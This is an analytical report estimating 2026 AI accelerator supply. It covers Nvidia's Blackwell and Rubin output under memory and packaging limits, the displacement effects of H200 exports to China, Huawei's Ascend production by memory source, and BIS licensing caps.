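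Nvidia's share of HBM is an uncertain input. Epoch put it at 69% by value in 2025. Nvidia buys the more expensive kinds of HBM, so its share by volume is probably lower, but a fall to 52% is still steep. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that Nvidia will account for 61% of the memory in AI chips in 2026. If only the share were changed to 61%, Epoch's model would give 6.9 million chips.

Epoch converts its 5.9 million chips to 23 million H100e, or 3.9 each. Epoch AI counts a B300 as 2.5 H100e, so the average depends on Rubin. Epoch rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. Its FP8 speed would be half that, 17,500, if the usual relationship between the two formats holds, and dividing by the H100's 1,979 gives 8.8 H100e. An average of 3.9 then requires Rubins to make up about 22% of the chips:

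0.78 × 2.5 + 0.22 × 8.8 = 3.9

Since a Rubin and a B300 carry the same amount of memory, a delay to Rubin wouldn't change the number of chips this model allows. It would lower their computing power:

| Rubin's share of the 5.9 million chips | Rubins (millions) | Total (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 14.9 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 18.6 |
| 15% | 0.9 | 20.5 |
| 22% | 1.3 | 23 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 26 |

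The total falls by about 630,000 H100e for every 100,000 Rubins that Nvidia replaces with B300s. It would fall by more than a third if Nvidia made no Rubins.

Nvidia's sales offer a rough check on Rubin's share. Nvidia sold $20 billion of the Rubin platform in the October quarter. If that doubles in the January quarter, and each Rubin sells for $45,000 to $60,000, Nvidia will have sold 1.0 to 1.3 million of them by the end of January. Epoch's total would then fall to about 21 million H100e with 1.0 million Rubins, or stay at 23 million with 1.3 million. Both the doubling and the prices are guesses, but Epoch's mix seems to be near the top of the plausible range.

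### How far the two methods confirm each other

Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast puts Nvidia's 2026 production at 9.6 million chips, 62% more than the estimate from Epoch's memory model. Compared with Epoch, Morgan Stanley assumes that more HBM goes to AI chips and that Nvidia gets a larger share of it. Its forecast also includes two million H200s, each of which carries about half as much memory as a B300.

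Those H200s are the weakest part of the forecast, because they would be mainly for Chinese customers and Nvidia's guidance for the January quarter assumes no data-centre compute sales to China. Without the H200s, the forecast falls to 7.5 million Blackwells and Rubins packaged during 2026. If chips are sold eight weeks after packaging, about 6.8 million would be sold that year.

Nvidia's compute revenue of $300 billion to $315 billion would then average $44,000 to $46,000 per chip, compared with $51,000 to $53,000 on Epoch's count. Either average is plausible for a mix of B300s and more expensive Rubins. If Nvidia sold the full 9.6 million chips, the average would fall to $31,000 to $33,000, and even B300s would have to sell for less than Epoch thinks Nvidia charges. Both methods therefore give roughly six to seven million Blackwells and Rubins sold. Including 1.0 to 1.3 million Rubins, these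 chips amount to about 21 to 25 million H100e, well above IFP's October 2025 forecast of 16.4 million for Nvidia.

These estimates are only partly independent of each other. Epoch calculated each designer's share of the HBM and CoWoS used in 2025 from the revenue-based chip counts, so those shares can't confirm the counts. It took its estimates of chips sold, added unsold stock and worked out how much memory and packaging they must have needed. This calculation can show that a count is impossibly high, since chips can't contain more memory than the world produced, but it can't rule out a count that is too low. Epoch put the chance that its 2025 chip counts required more HBM than was available at about 5%.

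Other comparisons are more informative. Epoch's revenue-based counts imply that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Chan and colleagues estimate 425,000 from supplier data, 13% more. Epoch's 2026 forecast also starts from memory wafers rather than sales. But the 52% share is an assumption, and Epoch's evidence on such shares comes from chip sales. Both forecasts depend on how many Rubins Nvidia makes, which affects the average price in one method and the number of chips per CoWoS wafer in the other.

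The methods should give somewhat different results even if every input is right, because some chips use factory capacity but are never sold. Epoch estimates that new export rules left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April 2025, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year.

### Whether chips for China displace chips for American buyers

Capacity limits also matter for export policy. In January 2026, BIS made licensed sales of H200s to China possible, on condition that they neither delay American orders nor divert factory capacity from chips for American users. BIS didn't say how to test this. In a March study, IFP proposed and applied a method that treats chips already in stock separately from chips Nvidia had yet to make.

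For existing stock, IFP found only weak public evidence of harm to American buyers. Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s, and few customers were buying them new. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying $27,000 per chip. American online sellers charged $30,000 to $34,000, but some large customers could get the chips for under $20,000. IFP argued that BIS would need private order and price data to settle the question.

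It found strong evidence that making new H200s would take capacity from better chips. The table lists the inputs and how scarce they were in early 2026.

| Input | Shared with Blackwell | Shared with Rubin | Evidence of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Closely related 4-nanometre-class processes | 85–90% of the manufacturing tools | TSMC said demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity |
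| HBM | The H200 and B200 use the same 8-die stacks | Two of the three suppliers make both chips' memory dies on the same process | All three suppliers had sold out for 2026 |
| CoWoS | Some of the packaging equipment | Some of the packaging equipment | Nvidia said capacity was oversubscribed until at least mid-2026 |

IFP estimated that each new H200 could delay three-quarters of a B200, because an H200 uses six HBM stacks and a B200 uses eight. In FP8 speed, that is a loss of 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations per second, 1.7 times the 1,979 trillion that China gains. IFP presents this as a maximum because it assumes that memory makers can't produce any more HBM. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, also concluded that extra Chinese demand would compete directly with existing customers.

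The best evidence that making H200s for China displaces other chips comes from March, when Nvidia stopped H200 production to wait for Chinese import approval and reportedly moved the capacity to Rubin. It had made about 250,000 new H200s by then. Later that month, its chief executive said H200 production would restart.

The ratio of 1.7 is less certain because it depends on which chip the H200 displaces. Chan and colleagues' 2026 forecast includes B300s, which have taller memory stacks, but no B200s. An H200's memory contains 48 dies and a B300's contains 96, so if the supply of dies is the limit, one H200 displaces half a B300. The computing power lost is then only 1.1 to 1.3 times what China gains. About a quarter of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States, so some of that loss would fall on other countries. If the memory would otherwise have gone to Rubins, and their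 dies took no more capacity to make than the H200's, the loss would be more than four times the gain.

Packaging is probably the weakest part of IFP's case. IFP notes that Amkor, rather than TSMC, was packaging most of the H200s for China. This fits Chan and colleagues' forecast, in which Nvidia gets 75,000 wafers at Amkor of the CoWoS type that H200s use, and H200s account for exactly that number. H200 orders would then use little of TSMC's own packaging capacity, though they would still use scarce memory and logic wafers.

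### How quickly supply can grow

IFP's calculation treats supply as inelastic, so extra orders take chips from other buyers instead of increasing production. This is nearly true within a single year. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), so a line that TSMC ordered in the spring could add little output before the end of the year. IFP expected SK Hynix's and Micron's new HBM factories to reach mass production no earlier than 2027. Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by nearly 50% during 2026, but it has only about a fifth of the market.

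Higher prices can't speed this up much. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the HBM in a B200 at $2,900, while Nvidia sells the chip for well over $30,000. Nvidia could pay twice as much for memory and still make a large profit. Its American competitors could do the same on many of their chips, so higher bids mostly change who gets the memory.

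The shortages continued after IFP's study. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, TSMC was still short of CoWoS, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity and was giving Amazon's chip unit more 3-nanometre wafers, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). These shortages make spare capacity in 2026 unlikely, though they don't prove that every H200 would have displaced another chip.

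Supply responds more over longer periods. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected designers to need one million CoWoS wafers in 2026, 595,000 of them for Nvidia, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By May 2026 the bank had raised those forecasts by nearly 50%, to 1.48 million and 875,000. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the bank also raised its forecast of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000. It did so because TSMC had decided to make 20,000 more 3-nanometre logic wafers a month, after Nvidia's chief executive visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, and packaging would have to keep pace. An order placed a year ahead can therefore lead to some new packaging capacity. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to reach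 260,000 wafers a month by 2028.

Memory supply may not keep pace, but designers can put less memory in each chip. Epoch reports that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes for Rubin Ultra, a later chip that was initially reported to have one terabyte.

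## Estimates of China's own chip production

US export controls bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers and bar foreign companies from selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for new logic dies. Huawei publishes its chips' specifications but not how many it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, and forecasts for 2026 range from 250,000 to two million.

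### Forecasts from June 2025 to September 2026

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000.

In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025), gave a much higher figure. It estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 of its best model, the 910C. A 910C joins two Ascend 910B chips in one package, according to the Taipei research firm TrendForce (2025).

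Patel and colleagues rejected the 200,000 figure because logic dies were plentiful. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million of them from TSMC in violation of export controls, and SMIC could make over a million more with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Huawei was short of HBM instead. Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks, including seven million in the month between the announcement of the US controls and their enforcement.

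SemiAnalysis expected this foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, whose HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million.

Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 100,000 of a newer chip with four dies, in an article carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That is 700,000 chips containing 1.6 million dies. Some later articles confused chips with dies. For example, TrendForce relays a Chinese report that Huawei would raise its Ascend capacity to 1.6 million "units". Bloomberg's figures also include dies that Huawei already had in stock, so they overstate new production.

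In October, IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output and converted them to between 40,000 and 146,000 B300e. It had only two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall by more than half, to 62,000 B300e, while Bloomberg's sources expected it to rise by two-thirds, to 160,000. The forecasts differed mainly because SemiAnalysis assumed Huawei would get no more foreign high-bandwidth memory, whereas Bloomberg's analysts thought it would keep drawing on its stockpile.

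In December 2025 McGuire estimated, as a median case, that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and one million in 2026, with the 2026 total split evenly between the 910C and the new Ascend 950. McGuire's aggressive case doubles these totals to 800,000 and two million. McGuire describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate and attributes a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 to SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis's own report had already given 805,000 as its main estimate for that year.

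Epoch AI's estimates, published in September 2026, are 800,000 chips for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. The 2026 figure matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship.

In the table's 2026 forecasts, a 910C counts as 0.81 H100e and a 950 as 0.51. The four-die chip in Bloomberg's report counts as two 910Cs.

| Published | Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | H100e in 2026 |
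|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 | none given | none given |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | up to 1 million dies | 700,000 | 650,000 |
| December 2025 | McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 660,000 |
| December 2025 | McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
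| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

### Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, by source of memory

Huawei got around the HBM shortage partly by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies: the 950DT, which has HBM, and the 950PR, which has slower memory that Huawei presents as its own kind of HBM. Reuters' sources described the slower memory as ordinary DDR, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). Epoch AI also thinks it isn't HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows it too far from the logic dies.

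Slower memory matters less when a language model processes a prompt than when it generates an answer. Processing the prompt, a stage called prefill, takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches. To generate the answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, so bandwidth limits its speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

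Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory and its source | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 1.6 | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 3.2 | 430,000 | 348,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 4.0 | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 4.0 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
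| Total | | | 1.5 million | 888,000 |

The H100e column is based on the chips' speeds. A 950 does 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 H100e. The 910C can't calculate in FP8, so Epoch compares it with the H100 in a 16-bit format, FP16. The 910C does 800 trillion of these operations per second and the H100 does 989 trillion, so a 910C counts as 0.81 H100e. These rounded speeds give a total of about 890,000 H100e, while Epoch's own figure is 880,000.

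SemiAnalysis's mix of Huawei chips for 2025 works out to about 590,000 H100e. From 2025 to 2026, the number of chips nearly doubles, but their total computing power rises by only about half because a 950 is weaker than a 910C. The 910C is also slower in practice than its specifications suggest. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well as an H100.

The 750,000 950PRs come from press reports of Huawei's plans. The 910C figure is a calculation. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 it had used about 7.6 million on 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, if a fifth of the packages failed. That leaves 2.8 million stacks. Each 910C needs eight, and with the same failure rate they would make 280,000 chips:

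2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

Epoch adds 150,000 more because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It infers the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result "highly speculative". Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, though other routes might exist. Without smuggled HBM, Epoch's total would be about 1.27 million chips, or 730,000 H100e.

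### Chinese HBM and the end of the stockpile

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. They provide about 120,000 H100e, 14% of the total. At 96 gigabytes each, they contain 23 million gigabytes of HBM, less than 1% of the roughly 3.3 billion that the world's memory makers produce in a year.

CXMT is only starting to make HBM in volume. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, and that XMC, a smaller maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT. Most of the new capacity comes too late for 2026 because of the five-month lag between memory wafer and finished chip. The gradual growth and the delay cut Epoch's estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT had run at its year-end rate all along,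 Huawei could have made nearly a million of these chips.

IFP reached a similar number in 2025, when it estimated that Chinese HBM could support 275,000 910Cs in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so IFP's estimate requires 2.2 million stacks from CXMT. The chips in Epoch's estimate contain just under a million. The chip totals are still similar because Huawei's newer 950DT uses only four stacks, which makes up for a slower start at CXMT.

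Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. Huawei could then no longer make 910Cs, which account for about 350,000 H100e, or 40% of its computing power that year. CXMT's growth could roughly fill the gap. In Epoch's model, CXMT's HBM capacity reaches 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027. If capacity grows steadily, about four times as many HBM wafers will end up in finished chips in 2027 as in 2026. Huawei could then make around 900,000 chips like the 96-gigabyte 950DT. These would provide about 450,000 H100e, 330,000 more than Chinese HBM supports in 2026.

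Production may therefore recover in 2027 from the drop that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that without foreign HBM or slower memory, Huawei would make only about one million H100e even in 2028, not much more than it makes this year with every source combined.

### Foreign parts inside Chinese chips

A finished Ascend chip can contain foreign parts, so it isn't proof that Chinese factories can make them. TechInsights took apart several 910Cs in 2025 and found TSMC dies and Korean memory, including an older kind of HBM, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). IFP noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found the same, and concluded that China might not yet have made any of these chips domestically in volume.

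The number of TSMC dies is consistent with that. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies, slightly fewer than the 2.9 million it got from TSMC, so it could have made every Ascend in those two years without any dies from SMIC.

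SemiAnalysis doesn't think this happened. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to be unable to finish many of them for lack of HBM. TrendForce reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, also had a lower count of TSMC dies, just over two million. That would have left SMIC to supply some of the rest.

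For the Ascend 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, which makes the 950PR on its newest process, N+3. There is good evidence that N+3 works for phone chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. Some of the Kirin packages also contained CXMT memory of the low-power type that Epoch thinks the 950PR uses.

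AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because their dies are larger. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 won't be viable for AI chips because yields will be too low. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

Huawei has partly avoided this problem by making its dies smaller. Each of the two dies in a 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, while those in a 950 measure about 400. At the defect density in Epoch's example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A wafer would provide about 14 working dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller. McGuire suggests that the 950 is weaker than the 910C because SMIC is struggling to make advanced AI chips. The smaller dies are consistent with that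 explanation, but they also make it easier for SMIC to produce the 950 in large numbers.

The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch's forecast need about 2.7 million good dies if a fifth of packages fail. To make them, SMIC would need about 4,500 wafers a month at a yield of 35%, or 31,000 at 5%, the lowest yield IFP cites for Ascends. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. Logic dies therefore probably don't limit Huawei's output unless yields are close to the lowest reported.

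### Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips and are increasing production. Cambricon gained customers in 2025 partly because Huawei couldn't meet demand, according to Gulf News. Few analysts publish estimates for these companies, so IFP used a rule of thumb. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that all the other Chinese designers together provided half as much computing power as Huawei in 2025. IFP averaged its two forecasts for Huawei in 2026 and added 50%:

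(62,000 + 160,000) ÷ 2 × 1.5 ≈ 167,000 B300e

IFP uses this figure for all Chinese production in its comparisons. It now looks low, because Epoch's forecast for Huawei alone comes to about 230,000 B300e by IFP's measure.

The 50% addition is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese output, which means adding only 25%. A TrendForce forecast suggests adding more than 50%. According to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to have 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to have another 23%. If Huawei had two-thirds of the combined 79%, as Bernstein's ratio implies, only about three percentage points would be left for Cambricon and every other supplier. If those suppliers had ten points,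 the right addition would be about 70%.

Adding 25% to Epoch's estimate for Huawei gives 1.1 million H100e for China as a whole, adding 50% gives 1.3 million, and adding 70% gives 1.5 million. The highest figure is the least reliable because it is based on shares of the server market, which may differ from shares of computing power.

Not all of these chips come from Chinese factories either. Most Chinese designers have no factories and can use TSMC or Samsung for chips that fall below the US limits. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, explains that BIS restricted this route on 16 November 2026. Foreign manufacturers could previously approve a Chinese company's chip themselves if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. They can no longer do this for chips made on 16-nanometre or more advanced processes, unless BIS has ruled that the chip isn't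 subject to the controls. The rule covers phone, car and networking chips as well as AI chips.

It came too late to change 2026 output much, but it could reduce Huawei's supply later. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC had room for AI chips partly because other Chinese phone companies could still use TSMC. If those companies move their orders to SMIC, their chips will compete with Huawei's Ascend AI chips for the same wafers.

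### The forecasts against reports from 2026

Reports from the second half of 2026 show that Huawei sells everything it makes. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August, and Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei acknowledged in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand. Neither report includes a shipment figure.

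Revenue is a better check. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Wu's Financial Times report, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*.

The 2025 revenue of $7.5 billion suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips was too low, because each chip would have had to bring in $37,500, about as much as a far more powerful Nvidia Blackwell. But the revenue doesn't prove that the real number was 800,000, which would mean an average of only $9,400 per chip. IFP's comparison of the 910C with Nvidia's proposed B30A implies a price of about $30,000 for the 910C. At that price, the revenue would equal sales of 250,000 chips, midway between the Commerce Department's figure and the 300,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's report. The revenue may include servers and networking equipment, and may leave out chips that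 Huawei keeps for its own cloud business.

RTHK reports 2026 prices of 50,000 yuan for a 950PR and 70,000 yuan for a version with HBM, or about $7,100 and $10,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. At the lower price, the planned 750,000 950PRs would bring in $5.4 billion. Tom's Hardware reports a later price rise of about 20%, which would raise that to $6.4 billion. That leaves $5.6 billion to $6.6 billion for the other half of Epoch's 1.5 million chips. If 320,000 950DTs sell for $10,000 each, the 430,000 910Cs would have to sell for only $5,600 to $8,000 each, which seems too cheap for a stronger chip that has sold out.

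Huawei's $12 billion revenue forecast is therefore more consistent with sales of around a million chips than 1.5 million, but it doesn't rule out the higher figure. The forecast is based on orders from the first part of the year, and Huawei may have received more since. The 950DTs are due in the fourth quarter, so many of them might not bring in revenue until 2027.

The 950PR could fall short of its target too. In March, Reuters' sources expected mass production to start in April and full shipments in the second half of the year, although Epoch puts the start in the first quarter. SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. At that pace, most of the wafers for 750,000 chips would have had to enter the factory by April to be finished by the end of the year.

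### Could outsiders be underestimating Chinese output?

Some past forecasts of China's chip production now look too low. The US government's figure for 2025 was a quarter of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch estimate. SemiAnalysis forecast at most 300,000 chips for 2026, but a year later Epoch put the number at 1.5 million, and even a cautious reading of Huawei's revenue suggests about a million.

SemiAnalysis was right that HBM was scarce but wrong to assume that this would stop Huawei from making more chips. It considered whether Huawei would use slower memory but dismissed this as unsuitable for leading models and for running them on a large scale. Huawei then built the 950PR with slower memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch's forecast. According to RTHK, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it after successful tests.

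China could also make many more chips of this kind. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to process 257,000 memory wafers a month in 2026, and only about 9% of CXMT's capacity goes to HBM. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and is building its own factories, which SemiAnalysis thinks could eventually produce more than SMIC. Outsiders may not learn of this output until someone takes apart the finished chips. If memory were not a constraint, SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than five million 910Cs would equal over four million H100e in 2026, almost five times Epoch's figure.

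That is an upper limit rather than a likely outcome. Huawei's customers need chips for training and generating answers as well as for prefill, and the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no other chips with such slow memory. Doubling 950PR production in 2026 would have raised Huawei's total to about 1.3 million H100e, the same as McGuire's aggressive case. If the other Chinese designers added 50%, the total would be nearly two million H100e. Nvidia alone is on course for more than 20 million.

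## What China obtains lawfully: licensed purchases and rented computing

Legal purchases of American chips could have added more to China's computing power in 2026 than all Chinese chip production. Chinese companies reportedly ordered two million H200s, or two million H100e, while estimates for all Chinese designers together range from 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e. Few of those H200s seem to have arrived, because Washington limited the sales and Beijing discouraged them. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, but that computing power is much harder to estimate.

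### From the H20 to the H200

The H20, Nvidia's weakened Hopper chip for China, does 296 trillion FP8 operations per second, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. The US government restricted the chip in April 2025, then began licensing sales to approved buyers in July. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but the company had earned nothing from H20 sales to China in the quarter to July. The Trump administration had announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds, but by the end of August it hadn't published a regulation to put this into effect.

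Licences didn't revive the trade. Beijing urged Chinese technology companies not to use the H20 (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia said its data-centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil" in the quarter to October 2025 and that it expected no change in the following quarter (Fortune, 2025). In early October, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (quoted in All About Industries). People still repeat his figure, but it describes late 2025, before the US government allowed sales of a stronger chip.

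In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and does nearly seven times as many operations per second as the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the licensing procedure, which took effect on 15 January.

Until then BIS had applied a "presumption of denial" to such exports, meaning it would normally refuse a licence. Under the new policy it considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832, but the B200, with 36,000, doesn't. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't use this procedure for a new chip designed for China to fit just under the limits.

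The seller must show that the chips aren't for military users and that the Chinese buyer will control who uses them remotely. The seller must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. Before export, an independent American laboratory must check the chips' specifications, which it can do by testing a sample from each batch.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial of licences for chips that go to China from anywhere else, so H200s packaged in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. It also presumes denial for companies headquartered in China that want the chips elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Singapore.

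### What the 50% cap allows

The January rule caps a seller's exports of a given chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the seller has sent to American customers for domestic use, measured in total computing power. The American amount is counted from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the limit as 50% of the product shipped, without mentioning TPP. For a single model the two versions are equivalent, because every H200 has the same TPP and it cancels out:

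H200s exported to China ≤ ½ × H200s shipped to US customers since launch

The cap on sales to China rises by one chip for every two H200s that Nvidia ships to American customers, and it doesn't reset each year. If Nvidia sold all that the cap allows, China would receive a third of the combined American and Chinese total. American customers now mostly buy Blackwells, however, and H200s that American companies install in foreign data centres don't raise the cap.

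IFP estimated that the cap would allow sales of up to one million H200s, which implies that Nvidia had shipped about two million to US customers. That is probably too high. Huang said Nvidia had shipped four million Hoppers outside China by October 2025. If three million of those went to the United States, two-thirds of them would have to be H200s, even though the H100 had been on sale for longer. If only half of the three million were H200s, the cap would be 750,000. Applicants must tell BIS the actual number of US shipments, so the agency knows the cap, which outsiders can only estimate.

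BIS intended the conditions to prevent China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but the cap on a chip's sales to China depends only on American sales of the same chip. One million H200s would equal 4% to 5% of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to sell in 2026 and would exceed Huawei's entire output for the year. Other chips that qualify, such as AMD's MI325X, have separate caps.

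The reported Chinese orders were at least twice what the cap allowed. At $27,000 each, two million H200s would cost $54 billion, slightly more than Huang's $50 billion estimate for the whole Chinese AI chip market. Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in early 2026, including about 250,000 new ones, so it could have supplied most of the permitted amount without making any more. Morgan Stanley forecast in May that Nvidia would package two million H200s in 2026, which seems inconsistent with the cap unless customers outside China wanted a large share of them.

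### How many licensed chips China received

Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import Nvidia chips, even when US rules allow the sale (劉, 2026, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*). By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing had begun encouraging companies to use Chinese chips instead, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, June 2026).

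Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, said in June that China's demand for chips still exceeded supply, according to ABC News. Beijing is reluctant despite this shortage partly because it wants to guarantee domestic designers a market. It plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of the core technology, including chips, according to Fortune.

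Nvidia had planned to restart H200 production after its pause in March, but in August it assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper chips to China (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)).

The words "no longer" suggest that Nvidia had shipped some H200s, but its published results are consistent with a wide range of quantities. A forecast that assumes no Chinese sales doesn't rule them out. Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter was $7.8 billion above its forecast, equal to the price of almost 290,000 H200s. Demand was strong everywhere, so there is no particular reason to think the extra revenue came from China, but a much smaller shipment could easily have gone unnoticed. Sales of 100,000 H200s would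 have brought in $2.7 billion, less than 1% of Nvidia's likely compute revenue for the year.

A forecast by Bernstein gives a rough idea of the scale. According to ABC News, Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rose to 50%. Nvidia would then sell about a sixth as much as Huawei. What this means in chips depends on how Bernstein measured the market:

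| If the shares refer to | Huawei's total for 2026 | Nvidia's implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million | 240,000 |
| Computing power | 880,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e |
| Revenue | $12 billion | $1.9 billion, or about 70,000 H200s |

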